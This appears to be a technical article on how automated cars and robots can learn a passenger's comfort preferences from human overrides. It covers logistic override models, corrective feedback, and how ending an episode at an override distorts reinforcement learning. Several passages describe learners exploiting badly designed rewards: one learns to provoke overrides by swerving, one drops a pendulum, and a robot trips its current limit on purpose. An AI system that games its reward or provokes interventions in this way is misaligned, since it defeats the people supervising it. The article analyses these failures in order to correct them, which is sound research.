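Suppose a car brakes gently (x = 1) on 100 occasions and hard (x = 3) on another 100. The driver overrides 5 of the gentle stops and 40 of the hard ones. According to the model, the logarithm of the odds of an override is w·x − b, so

w − b = ln(5/95) ≈ −2.94

3w − b = ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w ≈ 1.27, and then b ≈ 4.21. Each extra unit of braking multiplies the odds of an override by about 3.6. This driver would override half the time at a braking level of b/w, or about 3.3. Even with data this clean, the standard error of w from 200 stops is about 0.25, so w could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 1.8.

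Now suppose that the driver looks away half the time, regardless of how the car brakes, and so misses half the overrides. The recorded override rates then average 2.5% and 20%, and the fit becomes w ≈ 1.14 and b ≈ 4.80. The weight on braking, w, changes little. When overrides are rare, halving them lowers the log-odds by about ln 2, or 0.69, at every level of braking, and most of that drop is absorbed by the threshold, b. But b/w rises from 3.3 to 4.2, so the fitted model greatly overestimates how hard the car can brake before the driver objects.

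Real inattention is unlikely to be this even, and uneven inattention distorts the estimate more. A driver who watches closely in traffic, where the car brakes hard, but looks at a phone on the open road will mostly miss gentle stops. If the driver misses half of the overrides for gentle stops and none of the others, the estimate of w is 1.63. If the driver instead misses half of the overrides for hard braking, the estimate is 0.78. The same driver can therefore appear twice as sensitive to braking, depending only on when they pay attention.

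### When the junction is to blame

A car brakes hard more often near junctions, where drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to comfort. The Porsche commuters, for instance, often braked for red lights and at give-way points.

Imagine a driver who doesn't mind hard braking at all. This driver takes over on half of all stops near a junction and never anywhere else. Of the 100 gentle stops, 10 are near a junction, and of the 100 hard stops, 80 are:

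| | Stops near a junction | Overrides there | Stops elsewhere | Overrides there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle braking | 10 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Hard braking | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The totals are 5 and 40 overrides, as before, and a learner that looks only at braking will again estimate w ≈ 1.27, although the true weight is zero. The car will then brake more softly, possibly at the junctions where its driver was worried that it wouldn't stop.

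Adding a feature for junctions solves the problem in this table, because the override rate near junctions is 50% for both kinds of braking. This works only because the car sometimes brakes gently near junctions and hard elsewhere. If it always braked hard at junctions and nowhere else, no amount of data would separate the two explanations. The designer also has to think of adding that feature. The direction of the override helps a little, because a driver who finds the braking too harsh presses the accelerator, while one who fears the car has missed a red light presses the brake.

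### Learning from what the driver did instead

The logistic model does not use the corrective action, but a method for robot arms does. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes an arm that carries a mug too high above a table, so a person next to it pushes the arm down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and lifts the mug again when the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

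The robot first turns the push into a complete corrected path by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the force. It then adds up the features Φ along both paths and shifts its weights by the difference. For costs, the rule is

w ← w + α [ Φ(planned) − Φ(corrected) ]

If the corrected path is closer to the table than the planned one, the robot increases the penalty for height and immediately replans the rest of the movement.

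The rule follows from a model of the person. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to push toward paths that are cheap under their true weights and that don't require much effort:

P(corrected | planned, w) ∝ exp( −w·Φ(corrected) − λ‖corrected − planned‖² )

They approximate the missing normalizing constant near the planned path, which leaves the difference in features multiplied by w, minus the effort. The effort doesn't depend on w, so it doesn't affect the estimate of the weights. They also assume the true weights are probably near the robot's initial weights, with variance α. The most probable weights are then the initial weights plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far, so each new correction adds one step.

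In the example of the car behind the delivery van, the planned stop might have a braking total of 30 and a closeness total of 2 (these numbers are invented). The driver presses the accelerator, and the corrected path has a braking total of 12 and a closeness total of 5. With α = 0.01, the weight on braking rises by 0.18 and the weight on closeness falls by 0.03. The rise seems right, but the fall is doubtful, because the driver accepted a smaller gap in exchange for a gentler stop and may care about gaps as much as before.

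The rule also doesn't update the weights when nobody intervenes, because the planned and corrected paths are then identical. A car that penalized braking too heavily would continue to do so until the driver pressed the brake.

In a user study with a seven-joint arm, people had to keep a cup upright, carry it close to the table or steer it around a laptop. They spent less effort and less time pushing the robot that learned than the conventional one. But the researchers had chosen each objective and shown participants the right movement beforehand. The study therefore tests whether a robot can recover an objective that someone is trying to convey, which is easier than discovering people's own preferences.

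Cars have an advantage over robot arms because the planner has already computed its intended path, which can be compared with the driver's action as soon as the driver intervenes. Nobody knows, though, whether the van would have moved as predicted. Cars also have a disadvantage, because a driver's pedal input is imprecise, which is why the Porsche algorithm moved only halfway toward the driver's speed. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) retains the assumption that a correction conveys the person's objective, which is false when a driver brushes the pedal by accident. Both the arm and van examples also assume that the designer has listed the right features. If the list has no term for braking, the driver's correction will change the weight of another feature.

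### Good enough or not

A car may not need exact weights. Many supervisors just want it to drive well enough that they can leave it alone, and Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, build a method on this. Their learner gives each action in each state a cost score Q(s, a) and always takes the cheapest action. A drive with an override in it puts constraints on that score:

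- While the human leaves the car alone, its actions are good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Just before the override, the car's actions are bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- During the override, the human's action is better than any alternative, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The threshold B can be any number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. Each constraint the learner breaks adds a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. If the car steers toward a wall just before the human takes over, and that action has a score of −0.4, the penalty is 0.4 and training raises the score.

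The method can work with only a stop button, without the last kind of constraint. Spencer and colleagues prove that training on all the accumulated data then leads to a policy nearly as good, on these penalties, as the best one the learner could represent. The guarantee covers only the penalties, so it is weaker than it sounds. With B = 0, a policy that scores every action zero incurs none of the penalties as written. A policy can also stay on the right side of the threshold while the car makes no progress.

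The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The method used four features: leaving the track, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance to the intended path. The human expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The car practised a sharp right turn in 24 runs of up to 70 steps, and the researchers marked the 15 steps before each takeover (about three metres of driving) as bad.

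| Method | Human samples until no collisions | Total samples until no collisions | Jerkiness of steering at the end | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying full demonstrations | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| Copying only the human's corrections | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
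| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

The car that copied the human's corrections learned to avoid collisions sooner than the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning, and with half the total data. But it weaved, because most of its training data showed a human recovering from its mistakes. Expert Intervention Learning also used the smooth stretches where the human did not intervene, and its steering was about 38% less jerky. Neither car kept as far from obstacles as the human did. This is expected for Expert Intervention Learning, which aims to satisfy the supervisor rather than imitate the supervisor's driving.

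In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how strict the supervisor was. A very strict supervisor took over so early that the car saw few of the situations it needed to learn from, while a very lax one rarely corrected it. Intermediate strictness worked best. They then trained a program to steer in a racing game under a supervisor that scored similar-looking situations inconsistently. The program learned quickly at first but stopped improving well short of what a more burdensome method could reach. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* also warns that such methods work well only when interventions are consistent. This was a reasonable concern for the Porsche researchers, because their commuters behaved so differently from one curve to the next.

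*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the human takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region. In the reviews published with the conference version, one reviewer thought this would probably fail with real people, whose standards shift as the car improves and who cannot watch constantly. Another pointed out that a driver may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, so the learner would have to score each side below the other. Reviewers also asked what happens when the "bad" stretch is the wrong length. According to the journal version, performance declines gradually toward that of copying corrections alone. That result comes from a setting in which the car's planning horizon was much longer than the human's reaction time, so it may not hold for a passenger who complains seven seconds late.

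### Modelling the decision to step in

A fixed threshold treats a driver who was nearly annoyed enough to intervene like one who was perfectly content. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, keeps the gradations. Its formula weighs a gap in value against the effort c, but the learner doesn't know the values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık replace them with something it can estimate. They assume that the human chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). Then

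Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

where π_h is the human's policy. The difference in value has become a difference in log-probability.

If a driver would brake gently with probability 0.8 and hard with probability 0.1, the gap is ln 8, or about 2.1. With c = 1, a driver who means to brake gently and expects the car to brake hard will override with probability 0.86. With c = 3, the probability falls to 0.18, although the driver dislikes hard braking just as much.

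MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for the human's policy during training, and the other predicts what the human expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well the networks predict when the human does and does not override the robot. The other half measures how well the policy predicts the human's corrective action. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

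Korkmaz and Bıyık reached 80% success with a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, after four rounds of three attempts each. Ten people also supervised the arm, and the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network without the model, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. Beating that rule would be much harder in a car. The ten participants intervened 30–40% of the time, whereas the Porsche commuters started an override once every 1.7 minutes. At ten decisions a second, that is about one new override per thousand decisions, so the rule would be right about 99.9% of the time.

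The published experiments with MILE do not include driving. MILE uses only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do, which may not hold for someone who has just bought the car. The researchers set c themselves, so MILE does not estimate how much a given person minds the effort of intervening.

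Other researchers assume different rules for when a person intervenes. In *RLIF*, a 2023 method, the simulated expert intervenes with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, once the gap in value exceeds a margin. The values that trigger an intervention may differ from those that guide the correction, since people can recognize bad driving without being able to drive better. Its developers acknowledge that the rule may not represent real people. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the fewest assumptions, giving each combination of state and action its own probability of intervention.

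The meaning of an override depends on the supervisor's rule for intervening. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares two programmed supervisors in a driving simulator. In one case, a car proposes to overtake a slower vehicle. The first supervisor takes control whenever the proposed action differs from its own, so it keeps the car behind the vehicle. The second takes control only when its own action has a higher value, and it lets the car overtake. A learner that assumed the first supervisor used the second's rule would conclude that overtaking is bad, when the override shows only that the supervisor would have acted differently.

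### Several costs for the same overrides

Even with unlimited data, the logistic model could not recover everything about a driver, because it depends only on b − w·x, the difference between the cost of taking over and the cost of leaving the car alone. If a driver dislikes being driven at all, that adds a constant d to the cost of leaving the car alone, but adding the same d to the cost of taking over leaves every probability unchanged. Overrides therefore cannot show whether a driver rarely takes over because the ride is pleasant or because taking over is a nuisance.

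The size of w is also ambiguous. The model measures cost in units of the driver's randomness, so a driver with strong preferences and erratic reactions can have the same w as one with mild preferences and steady reactions. This makes it risky to compare w between drivers. Ratios such as b/w, or the jerk weight divided by the headway weight, are safer to compare because the randomness cancels.

Pooling overrides from different drivers can also bias the estimated weight. Suppose two drivers have the same weight on braking, w = 1.5, but thresholds of about 3.8 and 6.4. The first overrides about 9% of gentle stops and 67% of hard ones, and the second overrides 1% and 13%. Their combined rates are again 5% and 40%, so the learner estimates a weight of 1.27, which is too low for both drivers. Fitting a separate threshold b for each driver removes the error if each has made enough overrides. In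 their conference paper, Spencer and colleagues left experts with different thresholds to future work.

The absence of an override is the hardest to interpret, because the driver may not have been watching. A designer can multiply the predicted probability of an override by a, the share of the time the driver is watching, and try to estimate a along with w and b. Data from only two levels of braking can't determine all three. The original data fit a driver who always watches (w = 1.27, b = 4.21) and one who watches half the time (w = 1.79, b = 3.99) equally well. At a medium level of braking, x = 2, the predicted override rates are 16% and 20%, too close to distinguish reliably with a hundred stops. The predictions differ clearly only for very harsh braking. At x = 5, the attentive driver overrides 89% of the time, while the half-attentive driver can never exceed 50%. Collecting that data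 on a public road would be unsafe, and such a harsh stop would make the driver look up anyway. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze is a better source for a than the overrides.

Randomly varying how the car brakes, within safe limits and at the same places in similar traffic, would separate the effect of braking from the effect of junctions. Asking drivers why they intervened would help distinguish discomfort from worry. Neither method would reveal the constant d, but a planner doesn't need it to choose between two ways of stopping.

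There is little evidence that these methods improve comfort in real cars. Huang and colleagues estimated comfort weights from people's own driving and from smoothed paths. Spencer and colleagues used overrides, but on a scale car and in a racing game with no braking, and they measured jerkiness only in steering. Bajcsy and colleagues and Korkmaz and Bıyık worked with robot arms. The Porsche simulator study adjusted speeds without estimating a cost function. None of these studies fitted a cost function for comfort to overrides of a full-size car on the road and then checked whether passengers found the resulting ride more comfortable. The Porsche commuters' overrides, annotated with what each driver had wanted instead, come closest to the data such a test would need.

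## How ending the episode at an override distorts learning

A car can also learn from overrides without inferring anything about its driver's objectives. The simplest way is to reward it for driving and end the episode when the driver takes over. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) did this with a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, and described the result as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a full-sized car.

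### Driving until the safety driver takes over

The Twizy learned to follow the lane on 250 metres of private road. Its inputs were images from one camera, its speed and its steering angle, and its reward at each step was its forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver used the pedals or the wheel, switched off the automation or pressed the emergency stop, or when the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy.

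Random steering needed an override about every 7 metres, and driving straight ahead every 23 metres. A policy trained on raw images for 35 episodes needed one override on the whole road. When a second neural network compressed the images first, the car drove the road without an override after 11 episodes, or 15 minutes of training. These are the best results for each method, on one road at jogging speed.

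Kendall and colleagues say that the value of a state corresponds to the average distance the car travels before something goes wrong. With their discount factor of 0.9, this is only loosely true. Their system diagram shows ten decisions a second, so a reward one second ahead counts for 35% of its full value, and the estimate mostly covers the next second or two. The reward also does not measure comfort. A car that steered jerkily would score as well as a smooth one at the same speed, as long as the safety driver did not intervene.

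Some takeovers had nothing to do with the car's driving, for instance when other drivers wanted to use the road. The safety driver, unlike a customer, could then choose an "undo" task, which discarded the episode and restored the policy from before it. Kendall and colleagues also mention that the car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, and that the training signal gets weaker as overrides become rarer.

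Later work on real vehicles has often kept the drive going. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the human's action replaces that of an unmanned ground vehicle. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car that backs away from walls by itself after a collision. Simulator studies still commonly end the episode at a failure. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses CARLA, ends it when the car collides, leaves the road, or first crosses a lane marking.

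### The penalty nobody wrote down

Give the car a reward of +1 for every step and set γ = 0.99. Uninterrupted driving is then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so driving indefinitely without an override is worth 100. If an override ends the episode and the learner counts all later reward as zero, the step with the override is worth only 1. The override therefore carries a penalty of 99 that the designer never specified. An override 100 steps ahead still lowers the present value by about 37.

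Now suppose the reward is −1 per step, for example because the designer penalizes travel time. Driving on yields a return of −100 and an immediate override yields −1, so the best policy is to swerve until the driver grabs the wheel.

If drives never ended, adding a constant to every reward would shift all values equally and leave the best policy unchanged. When drives can end, the constant can change which policy is best. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning programs, uses this to expose a common bug. In one task, the program can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version and −1 in the other, so the two differ only by a constant. A program with a built-in bias toward ending episodes does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so a biased program can look good in any test where the bias happens to suit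 the task.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, used a variant of Soft Actor-Critic to train a program to balance a double pendulum. With positive rewards and a value of zero after termination, the program averaged a score of 8,662. Subtracting 10 from every reward made them all negative, and the program learned to drop the pendulum, which lowered its average score to 36.

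With positive rewards, ending the episode at an override teaches the car to avoid overrides, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary. It equals the discounted value of the reward the car would have earned had the episode continued. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty" in their setting and point out that it changes during training along with the policy's value. As the car learns to drive well, it loses more future reward when an episode ends, so the penalty grows even though the driver dislikes overriding no more than before. The penalty also depends on the discount factor. With the 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used, a reward of 1 per step gives a penalty of at most 9.

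A penalty of this size can make excessive caution look optimal. Suppose that driving briskly earns 1 per step and provokes an override on 2% of steps, while crawling earns 0.5 and provokes one on 0.1%. If v is the reward per step and p the chance of an override, the value under termination is

V = v / (1 − γ(1 − p))

When the episode ends at an override, the total reward is about 34 for brisk driving and 45 for crawling, so the car learns to crawl. But if the driver hands control straight back after each override, the true totals are 100 and 50.

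### What happens after the override

If every episode ends at the override, the car never visits the states beyond it, so it cannot learn whether the override was needed. In Goldman and colleagues' simulated taxi, the passenger made needless requests to slow down for a jaywalker. If each of these requests had ended the ride, the record would look the same as one in which the passenger had prevented an accident. Collecting more drives doesn't help, because they also end at the override.

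Needless overrides are therefore worse for the data than missed ones. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* compares the two on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with a programmed supervisor. Missed stops weaken the signal. If the supervisor misses half the stops it should make, the average penalty is half as large. A needless stop also keeps everything that would have followed out of the data. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the flight, policies trained with the paper's own method still succeeded 95% of the time. When needless stops interrupted 99% of otherwise good flights, success fell to 61%. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first error rate is per step and the second is per flight.

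Ending the episode at an override also concentrates the data near the start of each drive. In the more successful of the two Twizy runs, the car covered 195.5 metres in 11 training episodes, an average of about 18 metres before each reset. That was enough for a lane that presumably looks much the same throughout, but not for a route with a roundabout at the end. If a policy early in training provokes an override on 2% of steps, only about one drive in 430 lasts 300 steps, or half a minute at ten decisions a second. A roundabout half a minute into the route would therefore make up almost none of the training data, however many drives the car makes. The obvious fix is to start some drives just before the roundabout, which is easy in a simulator but tedious on a road.

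Ending an episode early can help learning. Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that "conservative termination leads to a better policy", but in Spencer and colleagues' simulations a very strict supervisor hindered learning. The difference may come from the task, since a car has to make some mistakes to learn how to recover from them, while driving on the verge teaches it little if it only has to stay in its lane.

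### Termination and truncation

When an override ends an episode, the learner has a choice of targets for the last step:

termination: y = r

truncation: y = r + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the state the car had reached when the driver took over.

*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, reports termination and truncation separately. It defines termination as an ending that depends on the state reached, such as a crash, and truncation as one that depends on time. An override fits neither definition well, because it depends on the driver and often also on the state, and the drive continues afterwards.

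Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule that covers this case. If an episode's ending is part of the task, the learner should count later reward as zero. If the ending comes only from how training was organized, the learner should add its estimate of that reward, whatever caused the ending. They demonstrated this with a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps. When the learner added the estimate at the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

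Mixing the two kinds of ending also distorts learning, because the learner averages conflicting targets when the same state sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't. For example, a driver might override at a certain roundabout on half of all drives, depending on mood. Under termination, with a reward of +1 per step, the target there is sometimes 1 and sometimes 100, so the estimate settles near 50. The driver's mood has then lowered the estimated value of the roundabout itself.

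Truncation seems to describe most overrides of a car in service better than termination does, because the trip continues. Termination makes more sense for overrides that prevented a crash, but the learner usually can't tell which ones did.

### A test with the reward set to zero

An appendix to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* isolates the effect of termination. The paper's method starts from a prior policy, the one the program has before it learns from overrides, and fine-tunes it with an added reward of −1 for each override. In the appendix, the researchers set this added reward to zero, so overrides carried no penalty and the policy should not have changed. They then ended episodes at overrides and treated the endings as terminations.

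The override rate still fell, but the landing success rate collapsed because training had come to favor avoiding overrides over preserving the prior policy's landing behavior.

Termination matters even when the added reward is zero, because it cuts off the other terms in the learner's objective, which are for staying close to the prior policy and keeping actions varied. The policy moved away from overrides, so the net value of continuing must have been positive. Had it been negative, the same mistake would presumably have trained the policy toward overrides.

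The researchers therefore use truncation. If e is 1 when an override occurs and 0 otherwise, the target for a step with an override changes from −e to

y = −e + γV(s′)

They also have a theoretical reason, since their proofs assume that the rules for moving from one state to the next stay fixed, and counting overrides as terminal changes those rules. The test used a simulated spacecraft and a programmed supervisor, so it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a car. But the mechanism shown in the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the vehicle.

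### A guess about an unseen future

Truncation relies on V(s′), which is supposed to be the value of letting the car drive on from the point of the override. If drivers always take over at that point, nobody has seen what the car would do next, so the estimate is extrapolated from states that look similar.

Suppose the car is about to clip a kerb when the driver grabs the wheel. The rest of the drive would have been worth 20 without the override, but the network estimates 95 because the state looks like ordinary driving. With a reward of 1, the target is about 95 when it should be about 21. Later updates spread this overestimate backward to the states that lead to the kerb. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions and recommend varied starting states, but starting a real car just before it hits a kerb would be risky.

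Truncation on its own also adds no penalty for overrides. In Kobayashi's experiment, for example, a real robot made of five motorized joints hanging in a chain from a bar had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and the episode stopped whenever a motor drew more than one ampere. When the value after the stop was set to zero, the robot learned to trip the limit as fast as possible. When the estimated value was used instead, it tried to swing well but kept tripping the limit, because nothing in the reward discouraged high current.

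Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, and the robot was not a vehicle. Still, the robot's current limit is a reasonable stand-in for a passenger's hidden discomfort, because both can stop the episode for a reason missing from the reward. Treating the stop as termination can teach the agent to seek it, while treating it as truncation can discard the only evidence that something was wrong.

### Putting a price on the override

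The most direct remedy is truncation with an explicit penalty c for each override, as in the fine-tuning method above, where c is 1. The designer then has to choose c, which is better than leaving it to the discount factor. In the example of brisk and slow driving, the car should drive slowly only if c exceeds about 26. Termination had in effect set the penalty, without anyone choosing it, at 33 for a brisk car and 45 for a slow one.

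The table compares the targets when γ = 0.99 and every state is worth 100 or −100. In the last row, the human drives for ten steps, which earn no reward, and then hands back control in state s″.

| Treatment of the override | Target | Reward +1 per step | Reward −1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination | r | 1 | −1 |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) | 100 | −100 |
| Truncation with a price of 20 | r − 20 + γV(s′) | 80 | −120 |
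| Continuing after the override | r + γ¹¹V(s″) | 90.5 | −90.5 |

Only the explicit penalty discourages overrides equally under both rewards. But it doesn't correct a bad estimate of V(s′), and it is the same whether the human taps the accelerator or prevents a collision. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the hidden costs that lead to stops, as in the Termination Markov Decision Process, where a stop becomes more likely as these costs build up.

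### Adjusting the value after the stop

Kobayashi's own remedy is to subtract a correction U, which is never negative, from the truncation target:

y = r + γV(s′) − U

With γ = 0.99 and the default setting, U is about one eighth of the sum of two gaps, one between V(s′) and V(s) and the other between V(s) and the discounted return from receiving the current reward forever. If r = 1, V(s) = 60 and V(s′) = 50, the gaps are 10 and 40, so U is about 6 and the target is about 44. The target would be 50.5 with truncation and 1 with termination.

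This ending gets a value slightly below the learner's estimate, whether rewards are positive or negative. On the double pendulum with negative rewards, the adjusted values scored 8,132, compared with 36 for terminal values of zero. The hanging robot learned to swing within its current limit. But the correction is a rule of thumb, and its size doesn't reflect how much a driver minded the car's behavior. It also shrinks as the value estimates settle, so a car receives almost no penalty for provoking an override at the end of a long, steady drive. On some tasks, the correction led to too much exploration and did worse than plain truncation.

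Another option is to learn what an ending is worth. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation-learning method, learns a reward rₐ for the imaginary state that follows the end of an episode. If the program stays in that state forever, the final return is

R = r + γrₐ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an rₐ of −0.2 acts as a penalty of about 20. The paper reports that computing this sum directly was much less stable than learning it step by step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) identifies another difficulty with tasks that have several endings, only some of which count as success. A drive can end with an arrival or an override, and if both lead to the same imaginary state, the learner gives them the same later reward, so the designer would have to distinguish between the two endings.

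### Letting the drive continue

If the car gets control back after an override, the learner can use what actually happened next. Honda and colleagues do this for collisions. Their scale car has a separate fixed controller that reverses it away from walls, and the learner treats the collision and the recovery as one long step. If the recovery takes L − 1 steps, the target is

y = r + γᴸV(s″)

If the episode continues after a collision, the return falls because of the explicit penalty and the time lost to recovery. In one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, that delay should reduce the value of later rewards by about a third, and the measured returns just before a collision did fall by roughly that much. When the episode ended at the collision, they fell almost to zero.

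The error from termination is therefore largest when the interruption is short, as comfort overrides often are. At ten decisions a second, a driver who taps the accelerator for one second delays the car's own driving by ten steps. That delay reduces the later value by about 10%, but termination removes all of it.

Honda and colleagues compared the targets on three simulated tracks. Their full method also uses *reward centering*, which subtracts a running average from every reward to keep the values from growing large.

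| Target after a collision | Average return on the three tracks | Test drives that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination | 53, 136, 162 | 70%, 87%, 73% |
| Continuing, recovery counted as instant | 11, 85, 53 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Continuing, discounted for recovery time | 47, 131, 84 | 50%, 97%, 93% |
| The same, with reward centering | 140, 235, 221 | 3%, 30%, 33% |

Treating recovery as instant made the car too aggressive, so the time lost does matter. But a target that describes the task correctly can evidently still be hard to learn, since the corrected target did no better than termination on any track until the researchers added reward centering. Combining centering with termination didn't work well either. When the researchers replaced their main algorithm with Soft Actor-Critic, the full method improved the return on two tracks and lowered it on the third.

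A collision with automatic recovery also isn't quite like an override. The recovery controller always does the same thing, while a driver may take the car through the whole junction that it was about to get wrong. The state after the override is then better than any the car could have reached alone, and the car gets credit for needing help. Honda and colleagues give no reward during recovery, which limits this credit when rewards are positive. When rewards are negative, the car avoids penalties during recovery, which is why an override still increases its return in the last row of the earlier table.

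### Removing the signal altogether

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed all variable-length episodes for a different reason. They were testing whether programs could learn tasks purely from people's comparisons of short video clips. In the standard versions of their simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and they found that this leaks information about the goal even when the program never sees the reward. They replaced this ending with a penalty that the program had to learn. In the Atari games, they still reset the game after a loss but hid the ending from the program, so it experienced one continuous episode.

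This works well in a simulator, but on a road the supervisor has to be able to stop the car, so a designer can hide the ending from the learner but cannot prevent it. Christiano and colleagues also had the video comparisons to teach the program what people wanted. A driving system that learns only from overrides has no other source of that information, so if the designer hides the overrides without penalizing them, the system learns nothing from the driver.

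## Learning a hidden discomfort cost from interrupted drives

A designer who keeps the overrides can try to learn from them what the passenger disliked. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete method for this. Its motivating example is a passenger who stops an automated car out of discomfort, perhaps because a manoeuvre that is safe for the car looks dangerous to a human. In the paper's model, the stop ends the drive, so the learner correctly counts later reward as zero. The car has to learn how its driving changes the chance of a stop.

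### Discomfort that adds up

In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The *Termination Markov Decision Process*, or TerMDP, adds an observer who keeps a running total of discomfort. Each step t has a cost cₜ, which depends on the state and the action and which the car never sees. At step h, the observer ends the drive with probability

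P(stop at step h) = ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b)

where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, as in the model of a single override. The constant b sets how patient the observer is before anything has gone wrong. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

In an invented example, b is 4, each harsh manoeuvre costs 0.5 and everything else costs nothing.

| Harsh manoeuvres so far | Total cost | Chance of a stop at this step | Increase from one more manoeuvre |
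| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 12.2 points |
| 16 | 8 | 98% | 0.7 points |

All eight manoeuvres contribute equally to the passenger's total discomfort, even if the passenger stops the car right after the eighth. The first seven raise the chance of a stop from 1.8% to 38%, and the eighth adds only 12 points. The same manoeuvre at the start of the drive would have added about one point. A naive learner would wrongly attribute the stop to the eighth alone.

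The table also shows why the learner gains little information when the chance of interruption is very low or very high. Near 2% or 98%, another harsh manoeuvre barely changes the chance, so the learner needs about 14 times as many observations as at 50% for the same precision. Very high chances are also almost impossible to observe, because the drive is usually interrupted before it reaches them. If the car made one harsh manoeuvre at every step, only about three drives in a hundred million would continue past the fifteenth step.

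The chances in the table apply to every step, and the total doesn't fall when the car starts driving well. After four harsh manoeuvres, the passenger has a 12% chance of stopping the car at each later step, and about 8% of drives would last another twenty steps. The value of b therefore has to suit the length of a step. At ten decisions a second, b = 4 would mean that half of all passengers stop a faultless car within four seconds, while a passenger who stops a faultless car once an hour has a b of about 10.5. With that higher value, each quiet step provides roughly 1/9,000 as much information as a step at which the passenger is equally likely to stop the car or let it continue.

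### What the quiet steps contribute

The learner estimates the discomfort costs c by maximizing the log-likelihood from the single-override model, summed over every step of every drive, minus a penalty λ‖c‖² that keeps the estimates small where there is little data. Each step without a stop lowers this score, and the drop is larger when the estimates predicted that a stop was likely. The score drops by 0.69 if the predicted chance of a stop was 50%, but by only 0.018 if it was 1.8%. A long drive without a stop therefore pushes down the estimated costs of everything the car did on it.

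Quiet steps also let the learner assign costs to particular moments. Suppose it had the exact chance of a stop at every step, and that chance was 12% before a manoeuvre and 18% after it. The logarithm of the odds rises from −2.0 to −1.5. Subtracting one from the other cancels b and gives the manoeuvre a cost of 0.5. The learner couldn't do this subtraction if it received only the outcome at the end of each drive. If a drive passed through two states and ended badly, the learner couldn't identify which state was responsible until it had data from a drive through only one of them.

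In practice the learner sees only stops and quiet steps, not probabilities, so it has to average over many drives. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each individual cost shrinks with the number of times n that the car has been in that state, at that step of the drive, and taken that action:

|ĉ − c| ≤ constant × √(κ S A H²·⁵ L³) × log(…) / √n

Here ĉ is the estimate, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum number of steps in a drive, and L is a known limit on the overall size of the costs. (The paper's main text has H where the appendix proof gives H²·⁵.) Quadrupling the number of visits halves the bound. Earlier results for similar problems bounded only the combined error in the costs, which leads to algorithms too slow to run.

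The factor κ measures how flat the logistic curve gets. It equals 1 / (ρ(1 − ρ)) at the flattest point that any possible drive could reach, so it is at least 4. In the example, where a drive can contain up to sixteen harsh manoeuvres, κ is about 57. If a drive could contain forty, κ would be 8.9 million, even though almost no passenger would sit through that many.

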